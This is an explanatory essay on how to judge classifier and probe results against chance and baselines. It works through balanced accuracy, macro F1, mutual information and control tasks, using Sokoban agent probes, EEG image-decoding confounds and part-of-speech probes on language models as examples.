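The accuracy is 84%, slightly above the majority baseline of 80%. Recall is the share of a class's examples that the probe labels correctly. It is 78/80, or 97.5%, for NEVER, but only 3/10, or 30%, for LEFT. Precision is the share of the probe's predictions of a class that are correct. The probe predicts NEVER 90 times and is right 78 times, so its precision for NEVER is 86.7%. For LEFT, precision is 3/5, or 60%.

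F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), and lies closer to the lower of the two. It is 0.92 for NEVER and 0.40 for both LEFT and RIGHT. Macro F1, the plain average of F1 over the classes, is 0.57. Balanced accuracy, the plain average of the recalls, is 52.5%. LEFT, with 10 squares, counts as much in both averages as NEVER, with 80.

Blind guessing again has an expected balanced accuracy of 1/n, however unequal the classes are. A guesser who names class i with frequency qᵢ has an expected recall of qᵢ for that class. The frequencies add up to one, so the expected average recall over the n classes is 1/n. In the example, always answering NEVER gives recalls of 100%, 0% and 0%, and a balanced accuracy of 33.3%.

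For macro F1, blind guessing scores at most 1/n. On a large test set, a blind guesser's precision for class i is the class frequency pᵢ, and its recall is qᵢ, the rate at which it guesses that class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it never exceeds their ordinary average, (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2. These averages sum to 1 across the n classes, so the mean of the F1 scores is at most 1/n. Guessing each class at its own frequency reaches this limit. In the example, always answering NEVER gives a macro F1 of 0.30.

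Balanced accuracy does not account for precision, so a probe can raise it by predicting rare classes too often. The resulting false alarms would usually lower macro F1.

### One Sokoban probe under several metrics

Bush and colleagues don't report how common each class is, but we can estimate it from their precision and recall figures. The share of squares a probe assigns to a class equals the class's frequency times recall divided by precision, and these shares add up to one. If the four directions are equally common, NEVER makes up about 80% of the squares for agent approach, with about 5% for each direction, and about 90% for box pushes, with about 2.5% for each.

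The accuracies can also be calculated from these frequencies and the published recalls. The table compares three ways of predicting agent approach: always answering NEVER, using the 3×3 probe on the raw observation, and using the 3×3 probe on the network's third layer.

| Metric | Always NEVER | Raw observation | Network activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 83.5% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy rescaled against majority baseline | 0% | 18% | 82% |
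| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| F1 for NEVER | 0.889 | 0.929 | 0.988 |
| Average F1 for the four directions | 0 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Balanced accuracy | 20% | 41.9% | 89.5% |
| Macro F1 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.90 |

Using the nine squares of the raw observation improves accuracy by only 3.5 points over the constant answer. Comparing accuracy with uniform chance, 20%, would wrongly suggest that these squares reveal most of what the agent is going to do.

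The F1 for NEVER would understate how much the network's activity adds to what the board already shows. It is 0.929 for the raw observation and 0.988 for the network's activity, but NEVER includes every wall square, which even the simplest probe can recognise, and always answering NEVER scores 0.889. The four directions are more informative because probes predict them badly from the raw observation and well from the network's activity. Macro F1 and balanced accuracy show this difference because they give the directions four fifths of the weight.

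For box pushes, where NEVER is even more common, accuracy hides more of the difference between the baseline and the probe. The 3×3 baseline gets about 92.4% of squares right and the probe on the second layer about 99.0%, but their macro F1 scores are 0.52 and 0.95. Accuracy can mislead readers who don't know how common NEVER is, but it is still usable if it is rescaled against the majority baseline, as the 18% and 82% in the table show.

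Precision can also mislead. Bush and colleagues list a precision of 1.0000 and a recall of zero for the 1×1 baseline on UP, DOWN and LEFT. The baseline never predicted these classes, so its precision is zero divided by zero, and the 1.0000 is a convention for undefined values. Judged by precision alone, the baseline would look perfect on three of the five classes. The paper correctly lists F1 as zero.

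None of these averages separates predicting that the agent will return to a square from predicting which way it will be moving, but the published figures allow a rough split for agent approach. Of the squares the agent revisits, the 3×3 baseline assigns a direction to about 51%, and that direction is right about 55% of the time. The probe on the network's third layer assigns a direction to about 95% of them and is right about 92% of the time. Guessing among four equally common directions would be right 25% of the time, so the probe predicts both the return and the direction.

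Bush and colleagues tested this separately by training probes only on whether the agent would return. Macro F1 was slightly higher than on the five-class task, which they took as evidence that the network represents directions too. Guessing can reach 0.5 on two classes but only 0.2 on five, so the scores are not directly comparable. The rough split above supports their conclusion without that comparison.

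### What beating the raw observation shows

The 3×3 baseline uses only nine squares, while the network's activity for a single square can depend on the whole board. Part of the gap between them therefore comes from information elsewhere on the board, and a more powerful classifier given the full observation might predict the agent's moves well. Beating this baseline shows that the network has gathered such information and made it available in a simple form at the square where it matters.

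The difference between probe sizes supports this. Enlarging the probe from 1×1 to 3×3 raises the baseline's macro F1 from 0.23 to 0.46 but the third-layer probe's only from 0.85 to 0.90, so most of the information is present at the square itself. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) applied the same kind of square-by-square probe to a Sokoban-playing network and also reported precision, recall and F1.

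Bush and colleagues intervened on the network's activity to test separately whether it uses the information. They built levels with a short and a long route, then added the probe's weights for particular classes to the activity at chosen squares to steer the network towards the long route. In the third layer, this worked in 98.8% of attempts for the agent's own path and 80.6% for the path of a box. Random weights of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

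In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) later examined a Sokoban-playing network's internals directly and found channels in its hidden state that store future moves. High activity in one of these channels at a given location means that a box there will move in the direction assigned to that channel. This is stronger evidence of a stored plan than any of the probe's scores, because it shows where the network stores the moves and how it extends them from square to square.

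## Forty image classes decoded from EEG

The EEG signal changes slowly over a recording session, regardless of what the person is looking at. If researchers show all the pictures of one class together, a classifier can identify the class from when in the session the signal was recorded. Its accuracy can be far above every guessing baseline even if it has learned nothing about the pictures. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about how much of one well-known result this explains.

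Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification*, recorded EEG from six people while they looked at photographs of 40 kinds of object, including pandas, pianos and pizzas. Each of the 40 classes had 50 photographs, so uniform chance was 1/40, or 2.5%. A recurrent neural network, which processes a signal moment by moment, identified the class from about half a second of activity with 82.9% accuracy. The best earlier result they cited was 29% on 12 classes.

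Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues (2016) had reported about 40% accuracy in an earlier version of the paper, which used fewer electrodes. They expected the first 120 milliseconds after a picture appeared to be the most informative, but the best accuracy came from activity between 320 and 480 milliseconds. They suggested that later stages of processing, outside the visual cortex, help people classify what they see. A classifier that recognised only the time of recording would not especially depend on the early response either.

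### Pictures shown in blocks

The 50 pictures of each class appeared one after another, for half a second each, followed by ten seconds of blank screen. The researchers split each class's block of pictures between the training and test sets, so every test picture was shown within seconds of training pictures from its own class, while training pictures from other classes were further away in time.

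In *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, Li, Johansen and colleagues argued that the classifier recognised the block rather than the pictures. They tested this on the released data and on new recordings from six people. An earlier version, *Training on the test set?* (2018), gives detailed figures for the released data and for one new participant.

The original network scored 93.7% on the released data, and 92.9% when given only a single millisecond of signal from a random moment while the picture was on the screen. A sample that short can reveal how far the signal has drifted, but not how a response to a picture unfolds. Removing frequencies below 14 Hz, which also removed the slow drift, cut accuracy to 32.4%. The 2017 paper described a filter of this kind, but Spampinato and Palazzo told Li and colleagues by email that the description was a misprint.

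In the new recordings, Li and colleagues showed the same pictures both in blocks and in random order. With the pictures in blocks and no filter, two of their five classifiers scored 100% on the participant in the 2018 version. With random order and the filter, all five scored between 2.1% and 3.4%, which Li and colleagues regarded as chance.

In their most convincing test, Li and colleagues used the randomised recordings, where every block contained a mixture of classes. They gave all the pictures in a block the same arbitrary label and trained classifiers to predict it. Without the filter, accuracy was nearly perfect, so the classifiers could identify the block from the signal. Li and colleagues also recorded one person three times with the pictures grouped into blocks by class, changing the order of the classes once. Without the filter, classifiers trained on one run and tested on another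 stayed above chance if the order was the same, but fell to chance if it was different.

They also trained classifiers on five of the original six people and tested them on the sixth, and accuracy was between 2.7% and 3.4%. This test is less conclusive because EEG differs between people, so a classifier can fail on a new person even if it has learned something real about the pictures. If all 11,964 recorded responses were independent, 3.4% would be about six standard errors above chance. But a classifier that recognises blocks gives similar answers throughout a block, so the number of independent observations may be closer to 240, the number of blocks. The standard error would then be about one percentage point, and 3.4% would be only about one standard error above chance.

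A permutation test would not have shown whether the classifier detected the image class or the time of recording. Shuffling the labels picture by picture breaks the link between class and block, so accuracy falls to about 2.5% and the original score looks highly significant. Shuffling the labels of whole blocks preserves the link, but with one block per class it only renames the classes, so a classifier trained on one person's data would score the same as before. If each class occurs at only one time, no shuffle of that person's labels can separate class from time, and researchers need a different experiment.

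### The reply

In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues conceded that slow drift had inflated the original score. With filtered data, the original network reached at most 21.8%. Their newer network, EEG-ChannelNet, reached 48.8% using only frequencies between 55 and 95 Hz, and they argued that activity this fast was unlikely to reflect slow drift. This argument is not decisive, because the strength of fast activity can itself change slowly, for example if a person's muscles gradually tense.

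They also applied classifiers trained on the picture data to the ten-second blank screens between blocks. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched the class shown before or after the blank, so chance was 5%. The scores ranged from 3.8% to 9.1%, and they concluded that recording time had minimal effect. However, a blank screen may produce activity unlike anything in the training data, so a classifier could score near chance on this test even if it relied heavily on recording time.

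Palazzo and colleagues then repeated the false-label test on new randomised recordings. The best accuracy was 11.4%, and they put the inflation at less than 10%. But their own comparison with the filter Li and colleagues had used gives higher figures:

| Network and training data | True classes, shown in blocks | False block labels |
|---|---|---|
| EEG-ChannelNet, all participants pooled | 40.5% | 15.8% |
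| 1D CNN, each participant separately | 33.5% | 19.6% |

With false labels, EEG-ChannelNet's margin above a 2.5% chance level is about a third of its margin with true classes. For the 1D CNN (a one-dimensional convolutional network, which looks for short patterns over time), the share is slightly over half. The chance level for the false labels is uncertain, however. Each participant saw 1,000 pictures in 20 blocks of 50. If every block had its own label, uniform chance on the false labels was 5%, and the two shares fall to a little over a quarter and a little under half.

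Palazzo and colleagues attributed the stronger effect in the other group's data to its longer sessions, which lasted over 23 minutes with no reported breaks, compared with about four minutes in their own experiment. Bored participants might stop attending to the pictures, leaving little but drift to classify. Palazzo and colleagues also argued that pooling participants makes it harder for a classifier to exploit one person's drift. These points may explain why the two groups found effects of such different size, but they don't show that the remaining accuracy came from the pictures, because each person still saw every class in only one block.

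### Forty thousand randomised trials

*Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger recording without blocks. One man looked at 40,000 different photographs, 1,000 from each of almost the same 40 classes, in ten sessions over about half a year. Each run showed 400 pictures in random order, ten from each class, for two seconds each with one-second gaps between them. The average brain response to a picture was clearly visible in all 100 runs. This partly answers the objection about inattention, although each run still lasted 20 minutes.

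A linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with flat boundaries, scored 5.0%, and the 1D CNN scored 5.1%. Three other classifiers, including the recurrent network from the 2017 study, scored between 2.1% and 2.5%. Ahmed and colleagues added three more networks in the version published in 2021. One of them, EEGNet, had the highest score of all the classifiers, 7.0%. EEG-ChannelNet, which had reached almost 49% on the block recordings, scored 2.5%.

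EEGNet found some information about the classes in the new recording, so the recording's quality alone can't easily explain the difference between 49% and 2.5%. This difference suggests that most of EEG-ChannelNet's earlier success depended on the blocks. Li and colleagues also appear to have been wrong to expect nothing from randomised pictures. They had only 2,000 per person, which may have been too few to learn from. With the first 4,000 trials of the large recording, the three successful classifiers scored just 2.9% to 3.8%. Accuracy stopped improving at around half of the full dataset.

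The lowest score, 2.1%, came from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples. This is about five standard errors below the 2.5% chance level if errors are independent. The balanced runs may explain the shortfall. For any picture of a panda, only nine of the other 399 pictures in the run show pandas, or 2.26%. If signals from the same run resemble each other, the classifier will often copy labels from within the run and score slightly below chance. Recording time may therefore have affected even the randomised experiment, though by lowering accuracy rather than raising it.

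### What an accuracy of 5% can consist of

An accuracy of 5% on 40 classes is twice uniform chance, but very different kinds of knowledge can produce it. Suppose that n equally common classes fall into G groups, and that a classifier always recognises the group but guesses evenly among the classes inside it. If group g contains n_g classes, a share n_g/n of the examples belong to it, and the classifier gets 1/n_g of these right. The two factors multiply to 1/n for every group, so adding up over the groups gives:

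accuracy = Σ (n_g/n) × (1/n_g) = G/n

For a given number of groups, their sizes don't affect the accuracy. A classifier that can only tell which half of the 40 classes a picture belongs to, and guesses within that half, gets 2/40, or 5%. One that always recognises pandas and guesses among the other 39 classes for everything else also gets 5%.

A decoder that classified 2.6% of the pictures with certainty and guessed uniformly on the rest would also get about 5% right. The 2.6% is the 5% accuracy rescaled so that uniform chance is 0% and perfect accuracy is 100%.

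The formula also shows how accurate a classifier could be in the block experiment from rough timing alone. Each block and the blank after it took 35 seconds. A classifier that could place a picture only within the right pair of neighbouring blocks, a 70-second stretch, would narrow the class to one of 20 groups and score 20/40, or 50%, without using any information about the pictures. The false-label results of Palazzo and colleagues suggest that drift in their data was less informative than that.

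### Mutual information from the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix records errors as well as correct answers, so it can show what kind of knowledge produced an accuracy. Mutual information summarises the whole matrix as one number, the amount by which the predicted class reduces uncertainty about the true class. It is usually measured in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, and identifying one of 40 equally likely classes takes log₂ 40, or about 5.32 bits.

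Let pᵢⱼ be the share of test examples that belong to class i and get the prediction j. As before, pᵢ is the frequency of class i and qⱼ is the frequency with which the classifier names class j. Then:

mutual information = Σ pᵢⱼ × log₂(pᵢⱼ / (pᵢqⱼ))

The sum runs over all cells of the matrix. A blind guesser would put a share pᵢqⱼ of the examples in each cell, so every fraction would be 1, every logarithm would be 0, and the sum would be 0 bits.

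For the classifier that identifies only which half a picture belongs to, 800 of the 1,600 cells are empty and add nothing to the total. Each of the other 800 holds 1/800 of the examples, twice the 1/1,600 expected from random guessing. The base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so the total is 1 bit. The same calculation gives 0.17 bits for a classifier that recognises only pandas. A single class makes up 2.5% of the pictures, so learning whether a picture belongs to it usually removes little uncertainty.

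Knowing the class of 2.6% of the pictures with certainty provides 2.6% of 5.32 bits, or about 0.14 bits, but only to someone who knows which answers are certain. The confusion matrix mixes those answers with the guesses. If the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, each row has 5% on the diagonal and about 2.4% in every other cell. The mutual information is then only 0.014 bits, the minimum possible at 5% accuracy with equally common classes. It could be much higher at the same accuracy, since a classifier that consistently confused pandas with pianos would get both wrong but still provide information about them.

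Small estimates of mutual information need their own chance baseline. Even when a classifier guesses blindly, chance makes the counts in the confusion matrix uneven, and any unevenness raises the estimate. For N examples and n classes, blind guessing gives an average of approximately (n − 1)²/(2N ln 2) bits. With 40 classes and 40,000 trials, this is 0.027 bits, about twice the 0.014 bits in question. With only 2,000 trials, it would be more than half a bit. Researchers can estimate this excess by shuffling the labels, then subtract it.

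### Pairs and growing sets of classes

Ahmed and colleagues report accuracies but no confusion matrix for the 40 classes. They did train classifiers on each of the 780 possible pairs, which offers another way to tell the possibilities apart:

| What the classifier knows | Mutual information | Expected accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Which half of the classes a picture belongs to | 1 bit | 100% for 400 pairs, 50% for 380 |
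| Whether a picture belongs to one particular class | 0.17 bits | 100% for 39 pairs, 50% for 741 |
| The class of 2.6% of pictures, nothing about the rest | 0.14 bits if the known pictures are marked, otherwise 0.014 | 51.3% for all pairs |
| A little about every picture | 0.014 bits | about 60% for all pairs |

The last row assumes that the classifier gives every class a noisy score and that the correct class has a small advantage. If the noise is normally distributed, an advantage of about a third of a standard deviation gives 5% accuracy on 40 classes and 60% on two.

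The SVM scored significantly above chance on many pairs of classes, and its best pair reached 70.8%. This maximum counts against perfect separation of any classes, which would have produced some pairs at 100%. It is also too high for a classifier that identified 2.6% of the pictures with certainty, spread evenly over the classes, and guessed the rest, because picking the best of 780 pairs would add only three or four points by luck. The results best fit a classifier that had a little information about many pictures, with some pairs of classes easier to tell apart than others.

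Ahmed and colleagues also started from a class in each classifier's best pair and added one class at a time, always choosing the class that gave the highest accuracy. The table compares the results with chance and with perfect knowledge of two groups.

| Classes | 1/n | 2/n | SVM | 1D CNN | EEGNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 70.8% | 66.4% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 56.1% | 52.5% | 35.1% |
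| 5 | 20% | 40% | 37.5% | 38.4% | 24.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 20.6% | 22.0% | 17.3% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 10.8% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 5% | 5.2% | 5.4% | 7.2% |

With ten or more classes, the SVM and the 1D CNN score almost exactly what a classifier would get by perfectly separating two groups of classes and guessing within them. They fall short of that score only on the smallest sets, which shows that they don't separate the groups perfectly. According to the paper's text, only the SVM had a significant pair, but its table marks the 1D CNN's 66.4% as significant. The table must be right, because 66.4% on 2,000 trials is about 15 standard errors above 50%.

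EEGNet's results show a weakness of pairwise tests. Its 7% accuracy on all 40 classes is the highest, and is more than knowledge of two groups could give, so it must be telling at least some classes apart. Yet its best pair is at chance, probably because each pair provides only 1,600 training pictures, compared with 32,000 for the full set. A low pairwise score can therefore result from too little training data rather than too little information in the recordings. The same shortage may have held back the SVM, although a perfect split between two groups should be fairly easy to learn from 1,600 examples. The recordings are public, so anyone could check by computing the full confusion matrix.

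The classifiers may have learned something other than the objects themselves. Ahmed and colleagues fitted photographs of different shapes to the screen by adding black borders at the sides or at the top and bottom. If photographs of some objects are more often tall, wide or bright than others, the brain's response to these features could account for the small margin above chance. An input-only baseline trained on brightness and border shape would show how much of the 5% these features could explain.

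### Statistical significance and size

If errors are independent, the standard error of chance accuracy on 40,000 trials is 0.078 percentage points. The SVM's 5.0% is therefore about 32 standard errors above the chance level of 2.5%, too far to be explained by luck. The nearest-neighbour result suggests that the errors are not quite independent, but no plausible correction for this would remove such a large margin.

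The same classifier is wrong 95% of the time. Its accuracy would be less significant on a smaller test set, at about seven standard errors above chance on 2,000 trials and about two on 200. The information per picture would be the same whatever the size of the test set.

The usefulness of a small margin above chance depends on its source. If every response contains a little information about the class, researchers can identify the class by combining responses to many pictures from it. But combining responses can't raise accuracy above 5% if the classifier can only distinguish one half of the forty classes from the other. In *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models*, Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found the more useful kind of margin when they trained classifiers to recognise which of four letters a person was writing. Averaging repeated recordings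 of the same letter raised accuracy for their best participant from 45% to 78%.

### Errors between neighbours in time

The pattern of errors can also reveal a timing confound. If a classifier relies on recording time, it should most often confuse classes recorded close together in time. Ravishankar and colleagues found this pattern in the published confusion matrix from earlier work on handwriting, in which participants had written all the examples of each letter together. Each letter was most often mistaken for the letters written just before or after it. A classifier relying on hand movements should instead have confused letters written with similar movements.

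This is good evidence of a confound, and it is clearest when the recording order is unrelated to the shapes of the letters. The absence of the pattern would be weaker evidence against a confound, because a classifier that recognised every block exactly would make no errors, and the false-label test would still be needed to expose it. Ravishankar and colleagues mixed the letters in a pseudo-random order for their own recordings and kept training and test trials in separate stretches of time. Their best classifier averaged 41.3% on four letters, where chance is 25%.

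Eye movements can be a confound, as well as timing. An earlier study had reported 94% accuracy on the ten characters of "HELLO, WORLD!", which participants wrote in separate boxes on a tablet. Ravishankar and colleagues trained a classifier on just one component of the signal, which tracked horizontal eye movements, and it reached 85.6%. Most of the reported accuracy could therefore have come from where people were looking.

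Random order does not remove every confound either. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) examined a dataset in which ten people saw the same 72 pictures, from six classes, 72 times each. Most studies of the dataset had tested classifiers on new responses to pictures already used in training, so a classifier could succeed by recognising individual pictures rather than their classes. By also testing the same models on pictures not used in training, Kilgallen and colleagues estimated that the published accuracies were 4.46% to 7.42% too high. Classifiers could even decode meaningless, invented categories when the test pictures had been used in training. The recording of 40,000 trials avoids this problem because each photograph appeared only once.

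## Part-of-speech probes on untrained encoders and random labels

Most words in a test sentence also appear in the training sentences, so a probe can often label a word correctly by memorising its part of speech from training. Its accuracy can therefore be far above 1/n even if the network learned nothing about grammar. Researchers check for this by replacing the trained network with an untrained one, or the real labels with random ones.

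### Networks with random weights

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed LSTMs, recurrent networks that update a hidden state at each word. They trained these networks on four tasks: translation, predicting the next word, predicting neighbouring sentences, and reproducing the input (autoencoding). As a baseline, they left other networks untrained, with weights drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 and random word vectors.

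The probe was a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. It took the hidden state at one word as input and predicted one of 45 part-of-speech tags, so uniform chance was 2.2%. The labelled text was about 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Zhang and Bowman trained the probe on 1%, 10% and 100% of the training sentences. They also tested a rule that ignores context and gives each word its most common tag in the training data.

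| Training data for the probe | Most common tag of each word | Untrained network, word vectors | Untrained network, first layer | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 88.3% | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

When trained on all the data, the probe on the untrained network scored more than 40 times uniform chance and 3.3 points below the best trained network. Most of this accuracy comes from the word vectors. A random vector holds no information about grammar, but it identifies the word because it is the same every time the word occurs. The probe can therefore learn which tag goes with which vector, and its accuracy almost exactly matches that of assigning each word its most common tag.

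The first layer adds context by randomly mixing the current word with its neighbours, so different combinations of words produce different hidden states. With enough examples, a probe can learn that "love" is usually a noun after one word and usually a verb after another. Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from the hidden state, choosing among about 1,000 words. Probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any of the trained ones.

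With only 1% of the data, the probe is trained on too few combinations for memorisation to help. The untrained first layer then does worse than the word vectors alone, probably because mixing in the neighbours makes the same word look different each time. On a scale where the most-common-tag rule is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, the best trained network stays at about 70%, 66% and 71% as the data shrink, while the untrained first layer falls from 38% to 17% and then to −40%. Training seems to have put the information into a form that a probe can learn from a few hundred sentences.

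The amount of data used to train a probe can reverse a comparison between networks. When the probe was trained on all the data, the untrained network beat every autoencoder at part-of-speech tagging. With 1% of the data, each autoencoder's best layer beat the untrained network's best layer. If only one training-set size had been tested, the conclusion about whether autoencoding teaches a network anything about grammar would have depended on the size chosen.

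Zhang and Bowman found the same pattern with 1,327 "supertags", which describe how a word combines with the words around it. Uniform chance is below 0.1%, but the untrained network reached 85.4%. The best trained network reached 93.1%, and guessing each word's most common supertag scored 71.6%. With so many classes, comparing the score with 1/n is almost meaningless.

Conneau and colleagues also tested sentence embeddings from untrained encoders. According to Zhang and Bowman, these encoders outperformed many trained models on several tasks, including identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contains. That task needs no grammar, and an untrained network hasn't learned to discard any words, whereas training may lead a network to drop details that its training task doesn't require.

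### What an untrained baseline measures

For a fair untrained-network baseline, researchers have to probe the same layer with the same amount of data as in the trained network. They should also repeat the test with several draws of the random weights, although Zhang and Bowman's two sets of random networks differed by at most 0.1 points in first-layer tagging accuracy. The method also works outside language, for example with a randomised Othello-playing network.

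Untrained encoders differ in how much of the network is random. Zhang and Bowman randomised everything, but Conneau and colleagues randomised only the layers above word vectors that had already been trained on large amounts of text. Such vectors can reflect tense and number, so a comparison with this kind of baseline measures only what the upper layers learned. A network can beat the baseline by only a small margin and still have a great deal of learned information in its word vectors.

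Higher probe accuracy on a trained encoder than on an untrained one shows that training made the property easier for this probe to decode. If accuracy is no higher, the result is harder to interpret, because the probe might decode a learned grammatical category from the trained encoder but memorise words from the untrained one. A random-label test can help distinguish decoding from memorisation.

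### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, keep the network and change the labels. A word type is a word as a dictionary entry, and a word token is one occurrence of it in a text. For the 45 part-of-speech tags, they build the control task as follows:

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each type, independently of the others. They draw tags at the rates at which they occur in the real data, so that the label frequencies stay similar.
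3. Replace the true tag of every token with the random tag of its type, in both the training and the test sentences.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activity with these labels, and measure its accuracy on the test sentences.

With random labels, the word "run" might be tagged as a determiner in every sentence, whether it is used as a noun or a verb. No network could have learned this assignment in advance, so the probe has to memorise it word by word. The highest possible score is the share of test tokens whose word types appeared in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

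Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on arbitrary control tags. High selectivity means that the probe can predict the real tags much better than it can memorise the arbitrary ones.

### Linear and multilayer probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers, using 39,832 training sentences from the same *Wall Street Journal* corpus. They compared a linear probe with probes that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

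| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but those with hidden layers can memorise random tags nearly as well as they predict real ones. The larger probes' 0.1-point advantage could therefore come from their capacity to memorise rather than from information in ELMo. Even the linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right, probably because a small number of common words account for most tokens.

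The control task measures how well a probe could memorise words' tags, not how much it did so on the real task. A control score of 92.8% therefore doesn't mean that memorised words account for 92.8 of the 97.3 points. In Zhang and Bowman's data, always choosing each word's most common tag gives only about 90% accuracy, because some words take different tags in different sentences. The probe needs information about context to get the rest right.

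The larger probes also made different mistakes. They were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but they often labelled the singular name "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe combined separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name, which the linear probe was less able to do. If so, the larger probe learned some of its distinctions during its own training instead of reading them directly from the encoder's representations.

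Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten raised the one-layer probe's selectivity to 16.6, because its control accuracy fell to 80.6% while its accuracy on real tags was still 97.2%. A linear probe with a similar restriction reached a selectivity of 33.0. Using fewer training sentences also raised selectivity for part of speech, which fits Zhang and Bowman's finding. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most common way to restrict probes, slightly lowered the one-layer probe's selectivity, to 4.1.

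Later researchers have used selectivity as a test for probes. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) probed the language model RoBERTa for 17 tags and reported 96% accuracy on the real task and 63% on the control task, a selectivity of 33 points. However, they trained the control probe for only as many steps as the real task had needed. Memorising arbitrary labels usually takes longer, so full training might have raised the control accuracy and lowered the selectivity.

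### Which layer looks better

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer gives higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with Proj0, an untrained recurrent network that takes ELMo's trained word vectors as input. They report accuracy and selectivity, and subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the control scores.

| Representation | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: real | One hidden layer: control | One hidden layer: selectivity |
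|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 (untrained) | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 95.5% | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

Both probes are more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but the second layer has higher selectivity, by 5.4 points with the linear probe. Word identity is harder to read from the second layer, as its lower control scores show, so Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on it must rely more on properties that ELMo learned. The second layer may still add information about part of speech, even though the probe with a hidden layer is slightly more accurate on the untrained network.

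This explanation is reasonable, but the selectivity figures don't establish it. The second layer is more selective because its accuracy on the control task is 6.0 points lower than the first layer's, while its accuracy on the real task is only 0.6 points lower. When real accuracy is close to its limit in every layer, selectivity mostly ranks layers by how hard it is to recognise words from them. A layer that lost word identity would rank higher without representing part of speech any better. Hewitt makes a similar concession in a blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, writing that the result "merely reopens the question" of why the first layer scores higher.

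Zero selectivity also doesn't mark the absence of linguistic structure. Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for predicting which word in a sentence each word depends on grammatically. They randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. ELMo could still encode grammatical structure, because three fixed rules may be easier to learn than English syntax.

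### Three ways to shuffle

Researchers can shuffle labels in several ways, and the results answer different questions. Suppose that a language has three parts of speech with frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that a network's activity identifies the current word but contains nothing else. Every test word also occurs in training, and each word's most common tag is right 90% of the time. A probe that reads word identity perfectly would then have these expected accuracies:

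| Labels | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| True labels | 90% |
| Test labels shuffled after training | about 38% |
| Training labels shuffled item by item | between 38% and 50% |
| One random label for each word type | 100% |

Shuffling the test labels leaves the trained probe and its predictions unchanged but breaks the match between predictions and answers, so the expected accuracy is that of blind guessing, Σ pᵢqᵢ. If accuracy on the unshuffled labels is much higher, tag frequencies alone can't explain it. This check needs no retraining, but that also means it can't show how the probe learned.

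Shuffling the training labels item by item destroys every link between activity and label, so a probe retrained on them learns mainly how common each label is. It predicts the most common tag for frequent words and whatever label the shuffle happened to assign for rare ones. A permutation test with this shuffle can rule out luck as the source of the 90%, but it cannot rule out memorised words, because the shuffled data contain no stable link between a word and a label for the probe to memorise.

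Assigning random labels by word type keeps that link. In the example, the representation contains only word identity, and the control score of 100% reveals this, while the first two shuffles would make the real score look highly significant. A low control score would rule out memorisation of word types as the main source of the real score, but a high one, as with ELMo, leaves that explanation open.

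Hewitt and Liang draw the same distinction between their control tasks and earlier experiments by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, which showed that neural networks can fit training data even when each example has its own random label. A probe may also fit such labels, but its accuracy on new examples would stay near chance.

### Properties that a network doesn't need

Untrained baselines and control tasks can't show whether a network learned a property because it was useful. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each training set shared one value of a property (past-tense main verbs, singular subjects or singular objects), so the property could not help with the judgement. They then probed the networks for that property using sentences with both values.

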